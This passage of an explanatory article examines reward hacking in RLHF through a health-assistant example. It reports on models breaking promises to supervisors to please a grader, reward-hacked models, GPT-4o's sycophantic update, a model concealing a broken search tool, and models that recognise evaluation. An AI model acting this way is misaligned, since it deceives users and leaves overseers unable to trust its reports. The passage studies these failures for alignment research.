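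For systems that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues also suggest penalising a policy for ending up in different situations from a reference policy. RLHF usually penalises differences in what the policy does in each situation. In a simulator of diabetes care, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference policy's doses, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far out of the healthy range. The researchers tried many strengths of each penalty and reported the best result for each, with higher numbers being better.

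| Training | Diabetes simulator, true reward (thousands) | Language model, gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no further training | −72.6 | 16.4 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 | 9.2 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | 16.8 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −74.8 | 16.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 | same as on actions |
| True reward | −43.4 | not tested |

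In the diabetes simulator, nearly all the difference in results came from the choice of what to penalise. For the language model, which gives one reply per episode, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, and the advantage of chi-squared over KL was smaller than the variation between training runs. A company would gain little by switching if its assistant only answers questions, but it has much more reason to consider it if the assistant adjusts a patient's medication every day.

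*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* argues that this method still optimises against one fixed proxy and offers no strong guarantee for broader classes of correlated proxies. The paper instead treats the task as robust optimisation over a whole space of correlated proxies.

### Errors that do no harm

All these results concern where optimisation ends up. How it gets there matters too, and some errors have little effect along the way. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyses *policy gradient* training, the standard kind, which shifts the policy in small steps towards higher average reward. In its simplest case, where each answer has a separate adjustable score $\ell$ that determines its probability, training without a penalty changes the score at the rate

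$$\frac{d\ell_y}{dt}=\pi(y)\,\big(\tilde r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability and $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. An answer gains ground only if it beats the average, and it gains slowly if the policy seldom gives it.

Some errors are therefore harmless. If the reward model gives an insulting reply −3 when the correct score is −1, little changes, because both scores are below average and training discourages the reply either way.

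The formula also explains why errors on very rare answers, such as the dangerous iron dose, do little harm for a while. At the start, the score of the blood test rises about 40 times as fast as the score of the iron, although the reward model prefers the iron. By a rough calculation, the blood test passes 90% probability after about 10 units of training time, while the iron takes over only after more than 1,000. Builders who stopped in between would get a true reward close to 1, far better than the 0.26 they would get with the best KL penalty. An error can therefore be harmless in a short training run but ruinous in the exact solution of the objective, so builders who keep training because the proxy reward is still rising remain at risk.

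Underrating a mediocre answer can even speed up learning. In one of the paper's simulations, the best answer had a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. When the mediocre answer was more likely than the best one at first, training on these correct rewards stalled at the mediocre answer. Changing its reward to −1 led the policy directly to the best answer. The researchers prove that the delay under the correct rewards can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

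The same effect makes partial credit risky. The researchers trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once. When it already followed one much more often than the other, giving half a point for each sometimes taught it only the easy one, while rewarding it only for following both taught it both. In other cases half points worked well, including some where all-or-nothing rewards failed. If a health assistant is nearly always kind but seldom recommends the right test, giving it separate points for kindness and accuracy might make it kinder without making it more accurate.

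Deliberately adding errors to the reward without knowing the policy well would be a mistake, because the same argument shows that a mediocre score for a bad answer can trap training at that answer. Even when adjusted using this theory, the usual measure of reward-model accuracy had a correlation below 0.4 with how much training improved the true reward.

### Averaging several reward models

Builders can train several reward models and optimise their average. If one model in ten scores the iron at 4 and the others correctly score it at −5, the average is −4.1, and training almost eliminates the iron at any of the three penalties. If all ten score it at 4, the average is also 4, and the true reward still falls to −2.56 at the weakest penalty.

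The Apple researchers prove the general version for reward models drawn independently from the same training process, for example with different random starting points. As the number of models $n$ grows, the policy trained on their average approaches the one that the process's average reward would produce, and the difference in true reward shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Using four times as many models therefore halves the effect of their independent errors. But if the process itself is biased, the policy approaches the one that the biased reward would produce. Reward models often start from the same language model and learn from the same ratings, so they tend to share mistakes, such as scoring reassurance too highly because the raters did.

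Some methods give less weight to rewards on which several models disagree. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, states the assumption behind such methods, which is that a reward's expected error is no larger than some amount that grows with the uncertainty. Errors that the models share break this assumption. When ten models all give the iron a 4, the method gives that score full weight, even if it is wrong. An ensemble is more useful if its members learn from different people or different evidence, such as one from patients' ratings and another from doctors' reviews of test results.

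### When the policy shapes the next reward model

Companies often run RLHF in rounds. The trained policy writes new answers, people compare them, and the company fits a new reward model before it trains the policy again. The policy therefore influences what the next reward model learns. If the health assistant has come to reassure everyone, most of the new answers will be reassuring, and the next reward model may learn a lot about kinds of reassurance and little about blood tests.

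Etienne Gauthier, Francis Bach and Michael Jordan analyse this loop in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. They ask what a policy would maximise if training took account of its effect on the next reward model, and find that it would be an effective reward with two parts:

$$\text{effective reward}(x,y)=r_\phi(x,y)+\langle \bar g,\ I(x,y)\rangle$$

The first part is the current reward model's score. In the second, $I(x,y)$ is the direction in which the reward model's parameters would shift if the answer counted for slightly more in its training data, and $\bar g$ is the direction that would raise the policy's average score. The angle brackets denote the inner product of the two, which is positive if they point in broadly the same direction. Standard training uses only the first part and treats the reward model as fixed. The policy therefore exploits the reward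 model's current blind spots, and the answers that do so fill the next round's training data. The researchers call the resulting decline *alignment collapse*.

A policy behaves better when training rewards it for influencing the reward model that scores it, because human raters can correct that model's mistakes. If the reward model overrates an answer, giving it more often leads raters to mark it down, and the next reward model will score it lower. The second part of the formula penalises the policy for that loss in advance.

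The exact term takes too much computation for large models, so the researchers use approximations. One compares the reward model's score for an answer with the raters' rating, and subtracts more the further the score is above the rating. Another needs no extra ratings and uses the change in the score during the last round of retraining. If an answer's score fell from 3.0 to 2.6, this method lowers it further, on the assumption that it would keep falling.

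They tested both versions on a language model with a billion parameters over 500 rounds, with another small model in place of the raters. A third model then compared the results on 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The version with access to the stand-in rater's verdicts beat standard training in 63% of the comparisons that had a winner. The practical version, which lacked that access, won 55%, and almost half of its comparisons were ties, so its gain was small. The researchers call these experiments a proof of concept. In simpler simulations, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent what people wanted, and a larger reward model often helped without changing the training method.

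The correction also treats the raters' verdicts as true. It can stop an assistant from exploiting a reward model that mistakenly overrates reassurance. But if the raters themselves overrate reassurance, their verdicts never lower the score, and the corrected method steers the assistant towards reassurance just as ordinary training does.

### Whether the system comes to pursue its reward

Besides making some answers more likely, training can produce a system that is trying to achieve something other than the reward. Turner's view, described earlier, is that reward strengthens the computations that led to it without necessarily becoming the system's goal. Researchers can now partly test this.

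*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is whatever process scores the model's outputs. Earning a lot of reward isn't enough to count as reward-seeking, because a model can do that without any idea of a grader. A model that serves users is hard to tell apart from one that serves the grader, because they behave alike whenever the grader rewards what users want.

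The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and the company's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy writes in the style its grader prefers, the model is following the grader. The documents give the grader and the leadership opposite preferences because a model that learned only the grader's taste might assume that users share it. The method mostly identified the right party in models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please a particular one, but it struggled with the model trained to please users.

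They applied it to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while the balance between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

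| Snapshot | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. Reward hacking seems to strengthen the tendency. On one set of tasks, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 33 points, while a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86. The same comparison for another model, Kimi K2.5, gave shifts of only 2 and 15 points.

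The o3 results come from unfinished snapshots and mostly from programming tasks, where graders are easy to notice. The increase was also weak or uncertain in some tests. Evidence from other developers is less direct but consistent with these results. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompts nor the model mentioned grading.

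These measurements are compatible with Turner's account of how reward works, but they make it less comforting. The early snapshot had also learned from reward and depended on the grader much less, so training on reward doesn't automatically produce a model that pursues it. But paying attention to the grader increases reward in almost every training task, so training is likely to strengthen that habit. The method can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other aim.

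The difference would show up when the health assistant believes nobody is grading it. Suppose doctors score its replies during training and reward it for recommending suitable tests. An assistant that had learned to care about patients would keep recommending those tests after the reviews stopped, but one that had learned to satisfy the doctors would have no particular reason to, even if every score had been correct.

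## Checking the chain and deciding which link to repair

To find out how the health assistant's users are doing and what to fix, the builders need measurements that training didn't use. Good measurements take doctors' time and depend on users answering follow-up calls, so the builders can collect only a small sample for each link.

### Auditing the chain

The builders start by writing down, for each link, what stands in for what, who or what makes the substitution, and on what instructions. They should also list every person, dataset and model that appears at more than one link, because links that share a source often share its errors. If the doctors who review answers also wrote the raters' instructions, their habits affect both the reviews and the ratings.

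Next, the builders take a few hundred answers and collect every measurement for the same ones.

| Link | Better measurement for a small sample | What the comparison cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Health → judgement | Blood tests and a follow-up call months later | How the user would have fared with other advice |
| Judgement → rating | Doctors review the rated answers, with the user's records | Mistakes that doctors and raters both make |
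| Rating → score | Several new ratings for each answer | Whether the ratings are right |
| Score → policy | Scores and frequencies of answers before and after training | Whether high-scoring answers are good |

Small samples give imprecise estimates. If 100 answers give a correlation of 0.7, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.58 to 0.79. With 400 answers, the range narrows to 0.65 to 0.75. Rare errors are even harder to measure, and finding no dangerous answers among 300 shows only that the rate is probably below 1%. Evaluators often don't report this uncertainty. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, which found that only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

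Doctors should grade answers on an absolute scale as well as compare them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* gives the example of a reply that opens with a refusal and then provides dangerous instructions. That reply might win a comparison with one that provides them straight away, although neither is acceptable.

After training, the builders repeat the measurements on new answers. They should draw some of these at random, to estimate averages, and others from the kinds of answer that training has made much more common, where exploited errors are likeliest. Suppose the follow-up calls show that users are doing worse. The builders can then trace the fault back from the policy, by checking how each earlier link judges the new answers:

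- If the reward model gives them low scores, training has failed to find what the reward favours.
- If the reward model scores them highly but new raters dislike them, the reward model is at fault.
- If raters like them but doctors don't, the fault lies in the ratings.
- If doctors like them too, the doctors' judgement is missing something about health.

This finds the faulty link nearest the policy. Other faulty links may lie behind it, so the builders have to repeat the search after each repair. The search also doesn't explain the fault. Ulurmak and Kurban stress that a symptom alone can't establish which of the four Goodhart mechanisms caused it. For example, raters may always have overrated long answers, or length may have been a good sign of quality until the policy learned to pad its answers in training. The builders could test this by padding some old answers and having people rate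 them again.

A similar experiment can reveal shared errors. The builders rewrite 50 answers in a warmer tone without changing the advice, then have doctors, raters and the reward model score both versions. If all three score the warmer versions higher, they share a bias that comparing their scores on the original answers would not reveal. This resembles SEAL's measure of feature imprint, but covers the people in the chain as well as the reward model. The experiment detects only biases that the builders think to test.

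### Choosing a link to repair

Suppose the audit finds correlations of 0.95 between health and the doctors' judgement, 0.7 between the judgement and the ratings, 0.9 between the ratings and the scores, and 0.9 between the scores and the policy. If the errors are independent, health and the policy correlate at $0.95\times0.7\times0.9\times0.9=0.54$.

| Repair | Correlation between the ends | How often the policy favours the healthier of two answers |
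|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 68% |
| Reward model, from 0.9 to 0.95 | 0.57 | 69% |
| Reward model, from 0.9 to a perfect 1 | 0.60 | 70% |
| Ratings, from 0.7 to 0.85 | 0.65 | 73% |

Partly repairing the ratings does more good than perfecting the reward model. If the links' errors are independent, the benefit of a repair depends on the ratio by which it improves the link, so a gain of 0.05 helps most at the weakest link. The builders should divide each repair's benefit by its cost. If better ratings cost ten times as much as a larger reward model, it may still be better to start with the reward model.

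Shared errors can reverse this ranking. In the earlier formula for two links, $c$ is the correlation between the part of health that the doctors' judgement misses and the part of the ratings that the judgement doesn't explain. For the repaired ratings, the correlation with health is

$$0.95\times0.85+c\sqrt{(1-0.95^2)(1-0.85^2)}=0.81+0.16c$$

Suppose the company improves the ratings by telling raters to prefer answers that sound like a good doctor. This eliminates careless clicks and raises agreement with the doctors to 0.85. But a confident bedside manner sways the doctors slightly too much, and the raters now reward it even more than the doctors do. In the extreme case, $c$ is −1. The ratings then correlate with health at 0.64, and the whole chain at 0.52, which is worse than before the repair. Repairing the ratings beats the small improvement to the reward model only if $c$ is above about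 −0.64.

Making the reward model agree more with the raters can also make it agree less with the doctors. This can happen if the model has learned enough medicine to correct some of the raters' mistakes, because closer agreement removes those corrections. In the most favourable case, where all its disagreements with the raters bring it closer to the doctors, it correlates at 0.94 with the doctors' judgement. Raising its agreement with the raters from 0.9 to 0.95 can lower this correlation to 0.89. The builders should therefore judge a repair by measuring the whole chain again.

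### Making expert judgement go further

Suppose the company decides to repair the ratings and can afford a few hundred comparisons by experienced doctors and many thousands by medical students. If it pools them, the students' choices will outweigh the doctors'. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, De Souza and colleagues, 2025) works out when the students' data can still reduce the expert data needed.

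In one example, two patients have headaches every morning. A student doctor blames stress and suggests painkillers. An experienced doctor knows that a headache after lying down can be a sign of a tumour, and orders a test. The student's advice is wrong, but because the student grouped the two patients together, one correction from the expert can fix the advice for both.

Zhu and colleagues set out four conditions. "Advice" here means the probabilities of all the replies that a doctor might give.

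1. Students give two patients the same advice exactly when experts would give those two patients the same advice.
2. Any advice that experts give to someone, students also give to someone, though perhaps to the wrong patient.
3. A small number of quantities, $D$, is enough to describe all the advice that students give.
4. If students advise two patients almost alike, experts don't advise them very differently.

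Under these conditions, the two policies differ only by a small *adapter* $a$:

$$\pi_{\text{student}}=\phi\circ\tau,\qquad \pi_{\text{expert}}=\phi\circ a\circ\tau$$

Here $\tau$ turns a prompt into a short list of numbers, $\phi$ turns such a list into advice, and $a$ changes one list into another. The builders learn $\tau$ and $\phi$ from the students' comparisons, freeze them, and use the experts' comparisons only to learn $a$.

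The reduction in expert comparisons comes from having fewer dimensions. The number of comparisons that guarantees an error of at most $\epsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^{D+2}$, so if $D$ is 3, halving the permitted error takes about 32 times as many. Without the students, the exponent depends on the number of dimensions in a general-purpose description of the prompt. If there are 50, halving the error takes about 4.5 quadrillion times as many comparisons. Fewer comparisons than the guarantee requires might be enough in practice, so the true reduction could be much smaller. The calculation also assumes that the first stage has learned $\tau$ and $\phi$ perfectly.

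The first condition is the easiest to check. The builders could show the students pairs of patients whom experts treat differently and see whether the students' advice also differs. If the students tell both an anaemic patient and a depressed one to rest, no correction to "rest" can be right for both. Zhu and colleagues wouldn't expect crowd workers without medical training to meet this condition.

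Students could meet all four conditions while being wrong about every patient, as long as they were wrong in a consistent way. Raters who agreed with experts 90% of the time could still fail those conditions by treating a dangerous symptom like a harmless one. The audit's correlations therefore don't show whether cheap ratings are worth collecting for this purpose.

### When feedback is unreliable in a few cases

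The company also saves expert time if it knows where ordinary feedback fails. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies feedback that is unreliable for a share $\alpha$ of cases. There are two possible views of what is best in those cases, and the learner has to find out which is correct. Acting on the wrong one costs $\gamma$, averaged over all cases. After $n$ cases, the expected loss of any learner, in whichever of the two worlds it does worse, is at least

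$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa},\qquad \kappa=4\varepsilon\,\operatorname{artanh}(2\varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the signal, meaning how far the feedback in those cases departs from a coin toss. With $\alpha=1\%$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this minimum falls to 37% of its previous value with every 1,233 cases. It takes almost 4,000 cases to bring it down to a hundredth of $\gamma$, and only about 40 of those cases tell the learner anything.

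Suppose something flags the unreliable cases as they arrive. If 60% of the labels on those cases are right, a majority vote over 230 such labels is enough to reduce the expected loss to a hundredth of $\gamma$. Only one case in a hundred is unreliable, so the builders still have to screen about 23,000 cases to find those 230, but they don't have to label the other 99%. This saves a lot of work if a computer can do the screening, for instance by picking out users who take five or more medicines.

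An imperfect flag saves doctors less reading. If it catches 90% of the unreliable cases but also flags 5% of the others, only 15% of the flagged cases are unreliable, so doctors would have to read about 1,500 flagged answers to find 230 unreliable ones.

Gaikwad calls the feedback systematically biased, and makes the labels right with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ in one world and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ in the other. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and raters choose between a blood test and rest. In the first world the blood test is best, and raters choose it 60% of the time. In the second world rest is best, but raters choose it only 40% of the time, so they again choose the blood test 60% of the time. The labels look the same in both worlds, so no number of them could show which world is the real one. The result about flagged cases holds only if the labels are right 60% of the time in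 both worlds.

It therefore applies to raters who are unsure, but not to those who share a mistake, such as favoring reassuring answers. The flag is still useful when raters share a mistake, because it shows which cases a doctor should check against test results.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

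OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

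Changes that are harmless on their own can add up. Suppose an honest reply scores 3 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 1.2. Any one change leaves the honest reply ahead by 1.8 points, but all three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.6. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's account gives no weights.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

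The ratings were the link in the proxy chain that failed, because a thumbs up partly recorded how agreeable an answer was. The new mixture of rewards then gave this error more influence. The A/B test couldn't reveal the problem because it relied on thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, which probably contained much the same error as the new reward signal. OpenAI overruled the testers, whose unease came from a different source than these measures.

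OpenAI's two accounts emphasise different causes. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer explanation, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that people come to regret, but a system can also raise long-term satisfaction by making people easier to satisfy, as Hibbard conceded in 2012.

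In the longer account, OpenAI mainly announced changes to how it tests and approves models. It made problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

### What laboratories test for now

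Tests published in 2026 cover several of the failures described here. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on HealthBench, a public test that grades health answers against rubrics. Long answers have more chances to satisfy a rubric, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. On the version for clinicians, it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the adjustment lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

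This adjustment deliberately offsets one error with another, and it works only within a certain range of answer lengths. Answers from a smaller model, GPT-6 Sol, averaged 977 characters on the general version of HealthBench, which OpenAI notes is outside the range it used to set the adjustment. OpenAI also had to correct Astra's published health scores 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the test, so audits need checking too.

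Other tests in the card look for harms that a single rating can miss:

- An AI plays a user in long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, and the conversation develops in response to the model's replies. The score is the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's policies. It doesn't measure whether a real user would be better off.
- The model faces conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. This covers only mistakes that somebody noticed.
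- The model gets a task that calls for a web search, but the search tool is broken. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in 77.8% of cases, compared with 1.6% for Astra. A health assistant that hides a failed search for drug interactions is making the same mistake.

*Automated Behavioral Audit* summarises how Anthropic uses one AI to investigate another. An investigator model holds 2,300 sessions with the model under test, based on about 1,150 scenarios written by people. It can play the user, make up tool results and rewind the conversation. A separate judge model scores the behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, while "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had become slightly more common. Measuring both matters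 for a health assistant, because a repair that stops it from falsely reassuring people might make it alarm them needlessly.

These audits share the weaknesses of AI judges, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. A company can partly address this problem by also checking conversations from ordinary use.

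### What each remedy costs

Repairing a link is only one of the options.

| Remedy | Must the builders know which link is faulty? | Does it help if links share an error? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten the chain | Yes | Yes, if the removed links carried it | Experts' time |
| Measure later outcomes | No | Usually | Delay and many participants |
| Add independent signals | No | Yes, if they come from another source | Building and weighting them |
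| Treat the reward as evidence | No | No | Computation and missed opportunities |
| Optimise less | No | It limits the damage | Part of the improvement |

*Shortening the chain* brings the largest gain in the example. If doctors judged every training answer themselves, only the links with correlations of 0.95 and 0.9 would remain, and the ends of the chain would correlate at 0.86. At half an hour per answer, judging one reply to each of InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts would take 15,500 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one doctor. Keeping the reward model but training it on doctors' comparisons would take less of their time. The ends would then correlate at 0.77 if the model fitted the comparisons as well as it fitted the ratings, which is doubtful with less data. The method of Zhu and colleagues might narrow the difference.

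*Measuring later outcomes* bypasses all the intermediate judgements, but needs many people. If one version of the assistant improves health by a tenth of a standard deviation more than another, the company needs about 1,600 users on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the time the results arrive, it may have replaced both versions. OpenAI, for example, released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Simulated hindsight is faster, but adds the simulator's errors.

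*Adding an independent signal* can work well. If the company had a second chain that correlated at 0.54 with health, and the two chains had unrelated errors, their average would correlate at 0.67 with health. If the chains shared most of their errors and correlated at 0.9 with each other, the average would reach only 0.55, which is why ensembles of similar reward models help little. Each new signal also dilutes the existing ones, as OpenAI found, and a signal is much less useful as a check once it is part of the reward.

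*Treating the written reward as evidence* means that the system no longer takes it literally. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this in 2017 under the name *inverse reward design*. The system assumes that its designers chose a reward that worked well in the situations they had in mind:

$$P(r\mid\tilde r,M)\;\propto\;P(r)\,\frac{e^{\beta V_r(\tilde r,M)}}{\sum_{r'}e^{\beta V_r(r',M)}}$$

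$\tilde r$ is the reward the designer wrote, $M$ is the set of situations they considered, and $r$ is a candidate for what they really want. $V_r(\tilde r,M)$ is the value under $r$ of the behaviour that $\tilde r$ produces in those situations. The sum runs over all the rewards they could have written, and $\beta$ is how reliably they choose. This is the standard human model, with a designer choosing a reward instead of a rater choosing an answer.

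Suppose the builders wrote a reward for pain relief when the assistant could recommend only rest and exercise. They left out kidney damage because neither could cause it. The company now lets the assistant recommend painkillers. The system considers two equally likely candidates for the reward the builders intended. In one, kidney damage doesn't matter, and in the other, it subtracts 100 points. The builders would have been equally likely to write the same reward in either case, so each candidate keeps a probability of 50%. One drug brings 2 points of relief and has a 5% risk of damaging the kidneys, while another brings 1 point and has no such risk. The written reward favours the first drug. Averaged over both candidates, the first drug is worth $2-0.5\times0.05\times100=-0.5$, so the system recommends the second or asks the builders.

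The method works only if kidney damage is among the things the system can consider. The sum over all possible rewards is usually too large to compute exactly. A cautious system will also pass up some treatments that would have been fine. Finally, the method can't correct a mistake the designers made in familiar situations. If they overvalued reassurance there, the system would conclude that they wanted reassurance.

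*Optimising less* is the easiest remedy. In the formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted to best-of-$N$ sampling, stopping at a quarter of the KL divergence where gold reward peaks still gives three quarters of the maximum gain. The builders need to know roughly where the peak is, but not which link is faulty. But stopping early leaves the faults in place, and if harmful answers earn more reward from the beginning, even a little training does some harm.

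Given the correlations above, the builders of the health assistant should probably stop training early for now and have their doctors work on the ratings, starting with cases that can be flagged automatically. They should also collect blood tests and follow-up calls from a sample of users, but keep those results out of the reward so they can still check the reward against them.
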